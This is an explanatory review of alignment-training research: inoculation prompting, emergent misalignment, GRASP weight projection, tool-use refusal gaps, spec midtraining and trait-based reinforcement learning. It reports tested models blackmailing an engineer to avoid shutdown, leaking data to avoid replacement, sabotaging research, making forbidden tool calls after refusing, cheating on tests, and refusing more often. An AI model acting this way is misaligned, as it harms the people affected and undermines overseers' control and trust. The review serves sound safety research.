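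Small changes in wording had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but the prompt was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Training with prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong solutions. Before training, designers can screen prompts by measuring how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour. Across the prompts, this measure correlated with success at 0.90 in the sentiment task but only 0.57 in the sycophancy task. In two other tasks, early results suggested that inoculation became less effective with longer training.

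### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The effect didn't appear when they presented the same code as teaching material. The original data fit both "write code with hidden flaws" and "be malicious", and the educational context made the second explanation unnecessary.

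Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether an instruction could do the same. In a harmless first test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. They then trained models on insecure code, on answers that gamed their evaluation, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases, while the models still learned the narrow behaviours.

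Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. They tested this by teaching a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. Telling the model "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

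### Inoculated behaviour can return

Inoculation makes unwanted behaviour depend on context, and some contexts can bring it back. Tan and colleagues could still elicit misaligned answers from inoculated models with system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), some of which only mentioned writing code. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

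*Conditional misalignment* (2026) measured how large this effect can be. In one experiment, models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Inoculated models gave them 2% of the time without a system prompt, but up to 13% of the time with certain system prompts. In another experiment, even an instruction to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant significantly increased misalignment in inoculated models. Testing with only the default prompt would have missed these increases.

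*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a made-up word that users are unlikely to type, then used it in place of the inoculation instruction when fine-tuning the model on risky advice. Prompts that resembled the training context still increased misalignment, even though they didn't contain the word. The model also responded more to the word itself than to its meaning, so negating the instruction often still produced misaligned answers.

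*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further round of training as a remedy. The researchers restore the inoculation instruction and train the model to answer as it would if the instruction were absent. These examples distinguish "misbehave when this instruction appears" from "behave well everywhere", and are the kind of data that inoculation had avoided.

### Removing a concept during training

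Developers can also intervene inside the model. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a concept such as malice often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions while the model trains. If h is an activation and u is a direction of length 1, the model continues with

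h − (h·u)u,

which has no component along u. Training can then no longer use the concept to fit the examples. But someone has to identify the direction first, and the model also loses access to the concept where it would be useful.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to avoid both problems with a method called GRASP. It leaves the model's existing concepts in place and only stops fine-tuning from increasing its reliance on one of them. The method works on the weight matrices that fine-tuning changes:

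1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each matrix, find the largest single component of the change. It consists of an input direction v, which the model reads from, and an output direction u, which it writes to.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every step, calculate the gradient g, the matrix of changes that training would make, and replace it with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

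The last formula is a projection that subtracts only the part of the update linking v to u. If v and u corresponded to the first column and first row of the matrix, it would set the top-left entry of g to zero. Most modern optimizers rescale updates, so the projection isn't exact in practice, but in the medical experiment described below it reduced the unwanted component's share of the change by an average factor of 49.

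### Why the largest change should be the spurious one

GRASP needs no labels because it assumes that the largest component of the weight change is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a malicious persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task pushes them in different directions because insecure code includes many kinds of flaw. The persona is also less likely under the original model, so it produces larger updates.

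Under these assumptions, they prove that the overlap between the directions found and the true ones is at least

1 − 2T / (S√r),

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here S and T are the sizes of the average push from the persona and from the task, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the persona's push is five times as large as the task's, and the task covers 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the remaining error.

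If the intended task is simple, it might instead produce the largest component. The theorem's guarantee would then not hold, but the algorithm would still subtract that component and could remove what the designers wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component and judging whether it looks spurious, so the method still relies on some human knowledge.

### Results on code, medicine and politics

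In the first test, a coding model with 32 billion parameters was fine-tuned on insecure code. Misalignment here is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent ones. The task score is the share of new programs that contained a vulnerability, which the model was trained to produce. Concept ablation has two rows because its developers used two methods to find directions.

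| Method | Passes through the data | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, first version | – | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, second version | – | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Projection with a labelled direction | 1 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Projection with a labelled direction | 2 | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 92.3% |

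GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept most of the task score. It had a higher task score than concept ablation after three passes, but about the same score after two. Blocking only one direction carries a risk. In the version with a labelled direction, misalignment returned with a second pass, apparently because the model found other directions in which to learn the persona.

The second test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP cut misaligned answers on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The model followed the style of the medical data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5. Removing the same directions from the activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85, so neither method was better on both measures. Removing them only when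 the model was in use cut misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer more often.

The third test used real writing: Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and 30% neutral, and then measured how often it gave right-leaning responses on other political topics. The probability of a right-leaning response rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP, so a little under half of the drift remained. The quality of the model's financial advice scored 0.77 out of 5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. The original model scored 1.69, so by this measure both kinds of fine-tuning made the advice worse.

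### What each method must know

The methods differ in what they require designers to know about the spurious feature:

| Method | What it changes | What designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Adds pairs of answers | Which answers are equally good |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction to the training prompts | The unwanted behaviour or proxy, well enough to describe it |
| Concept ablation | Removes directions from activations | Which directions represent the unwanted concept |
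| GRASP | Removes one component from each weight update | That the largest component is spurious |

Tie training is the only one of the four methods that needs separating examples, but it can work against features nobody has identified, provided they vary between tied answers. Inoculation and concept ablation can work when the training data are fully ambiguous, but only against features designers have already identified. GRASP also works on ambiguous data and doesn't require anyone to identify the feature, but it relies on a strong assumption about how the model learns it. If a model learned several unrelated proxies, removing the largest component might leave the others in place.

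Designers who don't know the spurious feature also have trouble tuning these methods. In all the experiments, researchers knew which correlation to reverse or which kind of misbehaviour to look for, so they could test for it. Without such a test, a designer couldn't tell whether 10% ties were enough, or whether a second pass through the data had brought the misalignment back.

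## Varied scenarios and taught principles in the alignment training of AI assistants

A company that trains a general-purpose AI assistant can't list every proxy the model might learn or show it every situation it will face. The company can add examples from more kinds of situations, or try to change what the model learns from each example, for instance by teaching it the reasons for the desired behaviour. Large developers tried both approaches in 2025 and 2026.

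### Refusing in chat but acting through tools

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models in these tests were agents that could use tools, such as an email account. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes Claude 4's failures mainly to a gap in its training data. The great majority of its training in harmless behaviour consisted of conversations with a user, without tools.

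Such conversations fit both "avoid causing harm" and "turn down harmful requests in a chat". Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training gives little guidance, a model falls back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on the name. The researchers also considered whether other parts of training had rewarded the bad behaviour by mistake, but this is less likely because misalignment fell as reinforcement learning went on.

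Outside researchers have found a similar gap in other models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools, such as a database of patient records, and tried to get the models to misuse them. All six sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 attempts. The benchmark scores only the final message, so in some of these cases the model may have looked up the data and then declined to reveal it.

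Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matching harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Command R had the lowest figure, but it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tool to use, so their wording may explain part of the difference between chat and tool use.

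Gupta and colleagues also found that in four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tools.

### Adding tools and kinds of task

The obvious remedy is to add tools to the training scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues took chat scenarios in which a user makes a harmful request, then added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. They left the user's request unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it. When they mixed these scenarios into reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on the agent tests, by a small but significant margin.

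Adding an unused tool produces separating examples for this proxy, because a model that declines harmful requests only when no tools are present now loses reward. This is true even though the tool looks irrelevant, like the floor colour in the red-box robot's room. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Other researchers have measured how task variety affects language models in general. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 programs that each generate problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku, and check the answers. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem and tested them on 50 other kinds. Every model did better when trained on more kinds. Each program can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference.

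They also trained a small model on all 400 kinds after its progress on its original 136,000 problems had stalled. Its average score on six standard tests rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continued training on the original problems raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing. Variety doesn't account for all of this advantage, because the programs also made their problems harder once the model solved 90% of the hardest current ones. In a separate experiment, this worked better than a fixed range of difficulty.

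Smaller comparisons mostly agree, but with modest effects:

- In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten kinds of optimization problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 53.0 for three kinds and about the same total amount of data.
- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports better results on mathematics tests after training on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds than on 25,000 real programming problems. The synthetic problems may have differed from the real ones in more than variety.
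- *CUA-Gym* (2026) tested agents that operate computers. Spreading 3,000 recordings over 80 software environments instead of 10 led to a modest improvement.
- In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 tool environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, though the second step also added fewer environments.

All of these studies measure skill rather than goals. They are relevant to proxies because a shortcut that works for Sudoku is unlikely to work for sorting, so varied tasks leave fewer shortcuts that succeed everywhere. But if all 400 programs had the same flaw in how they check answers, a model could learn to exploit it, and adding more programs with that flaw wouldn't help.

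### Near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on situations like those in the tests. They generated scenarios in which the assistant has a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't act unethically. The average misalignment rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

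This is a surprisingly weak result for 10,000 separating examples. In each one, an assistant following "achieve the goal at any cost" would commit sabotage, and the training answer shows the assistant doing something else. But an assistant can avoid sabotage without rejecting it, for instance by continuing its routine work and ignoring the opportunity.

The researchers therefore generated new answers after asking the model, in an extra system prompt, for qualities such as openness and respect for rules. They removed that prompt before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them reduced misalignment to about 3%.

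A later dataset, "difficult advice", resembles the test less. In it, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, with no unethical action of its own to avoid.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens (word pieces) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, answers with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
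| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting of answers | 3 million | 19% |

In the final rewriting step, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Omitting this step removed most of the benefit, while omitting a similar revision of the users' questions raised misalignment only to 2%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than the quality of the scenarios, at least in this pipeline.

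The most useful of these changes to the data didn't add situations. An assistant's training answer can include the reason for a choice, unlike a classifier's one-word label. An answer that considers sabotage and rejects it as dishonest rules out more explanations of the assistant's behaviour than one that doesn't mention it.

Anthropic designed both the tests and the training, and at a 1% failure rate, too few failures remain to rank the methods. In a broader automated assessment, which is more informative, training on near-copies of the tests didn't reduce misalignment, and the model trained on difficult advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways.

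### Teaching the reasons before the examples

If reasons help when they are part of the answers, a developer could also teach them separately. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from a model spec, which is a document like Anthropic's constitution. Their method adds one stage to the usual training:

1. Take a model that has finished pretraining on general text.
2. Train it on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. This is the midtraining stage.
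3. Fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

The researchers first tested this on deliberately ambiguous data. The fine-tuning conversations expressed only preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect valuing either affordability or American culture. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation, midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each spec, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy midtrained on the affordability spec came to prefer affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the other copy endorsed more pro-American political positions.

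The midtraining thus acted as an inductive bias that settled a question the fine-tuning data left open. The equivalent for the red-box robot would be to train it first on a manual explaining that customers need what is in the red box, then on 1,000 episodes with the box at the north wall.

A more realistic test used a spec that explains, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort an AI's judgement. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations without tools. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, learned that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. The table shows how often it took a harmful action.

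| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data required. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the midtraining documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Fine-tuning alone needed about 40 times as much data to match midtraining plus fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B, it needed about 60 times as much without written reasoning and 10 times as much with it. These ratios exclude the midtraining documents, so the saving in total data is smaller.

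On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up with midtraining at the largest amounts of data. Both methods had almost no failures left by then, so the test can't show whether midtraining still made a difference. Each result also comes from a single training run. Midtraining might be unnecessary with enough examples, or a harder test might show that it still helps.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a spec. One stated five rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third instead added detailed sub-rules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misalignment. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules added, and 2% with reasons added.

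### Documents that are both data and bias

Midtraining documents can influence a model in two ways. They may change what it learns from later examples, as an inductive bias does, or they may simply teach it the behaviour directly, as more training data would. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two by repeating the cheese experiment with and without each stage. If T is how strongly a model expresses a value, they calculated

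T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose that T is 0.50 with neither the documents nor the cheese conversations, 0.55 with only the conversations, 0.60 with only the documents, and 0.80 with both. The conversation stage adds 0.05 on its own and the document stage adds 0.10, for a sum of 0.15. Together they add 0.30, so the extra effect of combining them is 0.15.

Across six models and two values, this extra effect was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama showed a clear effect for America but not for affordability, and Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse. The researchers found strong evidence that documents shift a model's values directly, but only weak evidence that they change what it learns from the cheese conversations. They couldn't replicate the original experiment exactly because Li and colleagues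 had not released all of their data and scoring code.

The results on harmful actions replicated better. Using the released models, Baines and colleagues measured harmful action rates of 3% for Qwen2.5-32B and 11% for Qwen3-32B, close to the original 5% and 7%. This confirmation is valuable because most of the original researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

Baines and colleagues invented a trading world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to voyages. The AI can follow a charter that shares out work by fixed rules or pick the cheapest crew to maximize profit. They midtrained models on documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 cases in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in testing, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while one trained on documents about profit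 chose profit 92% of the time.

The charter also had two rules that the midtraining documents described but the fine-tuning examples never showed. After fine-tuning on cases where the assistant followed the charter when it conflicted with profit, the largest model obeyed these two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without charter documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when documents that only described the rules replaced documents that worked through examples of them. Some of the apparent effect of teaching principles therefore comes from ordinary training on examples, presented as articles or reports.

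### A few conflicting examples

The preference for the charter was also easy to overturn. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning cases, or 2%, with cases in which the motives conflicted and the assistant chose profit. The model then followed the charter in 13% of test cases, down from 90%. The equivalent change for the model midtrained on profit cut its profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

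"Maximize profit" fits all 8,192 cases in the altered data, while "follow the charter" fits only 8,028. The other 164 are separating examples that favour profit, and the model learned to favour profit from them. A developer would want the model to learn this way if the separating examples were correct. But a similar number of mistaken examples could undo the midtraining, and large training sets are bound to contain some mistakes.

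In ordinary conversation, the altered model and the original described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer who only asked the model about its values wouldn't have noticed the change.

Midtraining was somewhat more robust in the email-agent test. On Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that contradicted the spec raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining. With 20% contradictory answers, the midtrained model was no better than the original one. For Qwen3-32B, this happened only at 80%. Most results in both experiments come from one training run per condition.

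### Whether the effect lasts

Assistants undergo extensive training after midtraining, much of it reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers midtrained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents, many of them fictional, about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on the same number of tokens about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

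On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour scored highest and the one trained on bad behaviour scored lowest, as expected. In more realistic conversations, these two copies usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tests, all three had about the same average score. On one test of concern for human well-being, documents about misbehaving AIs led to better results than documents about well-behaved ones. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may simply have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

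Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect lasted. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, and so encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers to reasoning problems.

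The documents also differed, with Anthropic's explaining a whole set of principles and OpenAI's showing AIs making particular choices. The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

Baines and colleagues found some evidence that the type of later training matters. In another model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the ambiguous crew assignments by imitating worked answers, but by only 8 points when it learned them through reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

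### Rewarding good behaviour in one area

Reinforcement learning can also teach good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. They used these conversations for 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning and rewarded answers that showed the traits. A comparison model had the same amount of training on only the usual data.

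The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users. The improvement was significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

Varied scenarios alone had no measurable effect in a control that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. Scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits significantly improved scores on seven.

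Variety of subject matter wasn't necessary either. When Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% to health conversations, the model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned from narrow training spreads to other areas. The result suggests that the model already linked honesty about medicine with honesty about code, so rewarding one strengthened the other. Broad generalization from narrow data depends on such links, which are part of the model's inductive bias from earlier training.

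The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Refusing can be an easy way to avoid a bad answer, so this is another possible explanation for its better results. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

The model might also have learned to recognize tests. On 16 tests built from real user conversations, which should be harder to recognize, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Some of the larger overall gain may be specific to artificial tests, or the 16 may measure behaviours that are harder to improve. Some of the 53 tests are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check those results.

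### New proxies in the training answers

Synthetic alignment data can introduce spurious correlations of its own. In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind adapted Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed good traits improved scores on all four of the team's alignment tests, and midtraining improved scores on most of them. But the team spent weeks failing to get midtraining to work, and early versions often damaged the model's general abilities.

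In one early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but a model trained on them always asked for clarification, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" The data contained too few clear requests to distinguish the intended goal of asking when a request is unclear from the proxy of always asking.

The team then had a language model search batches of training answers for recurring patterns and count how often each one appeared. One common pattern was opening with validation of the user's feelings, which the researchers suspected was related to endorsing users' delusions. Removing the examples that did this reduced such openings in the trained model from 26% to 20%, but didn't change how often the model endorsed delusions. The search can therefore find a proxy nobody had thought of, but it doesn't show which patterns cause harm.

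Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data also helped prevent strange behaviour. Such data include many requests that don't call for the trait, and these examples can separate showing the trait when it is appropriate from always showing it.
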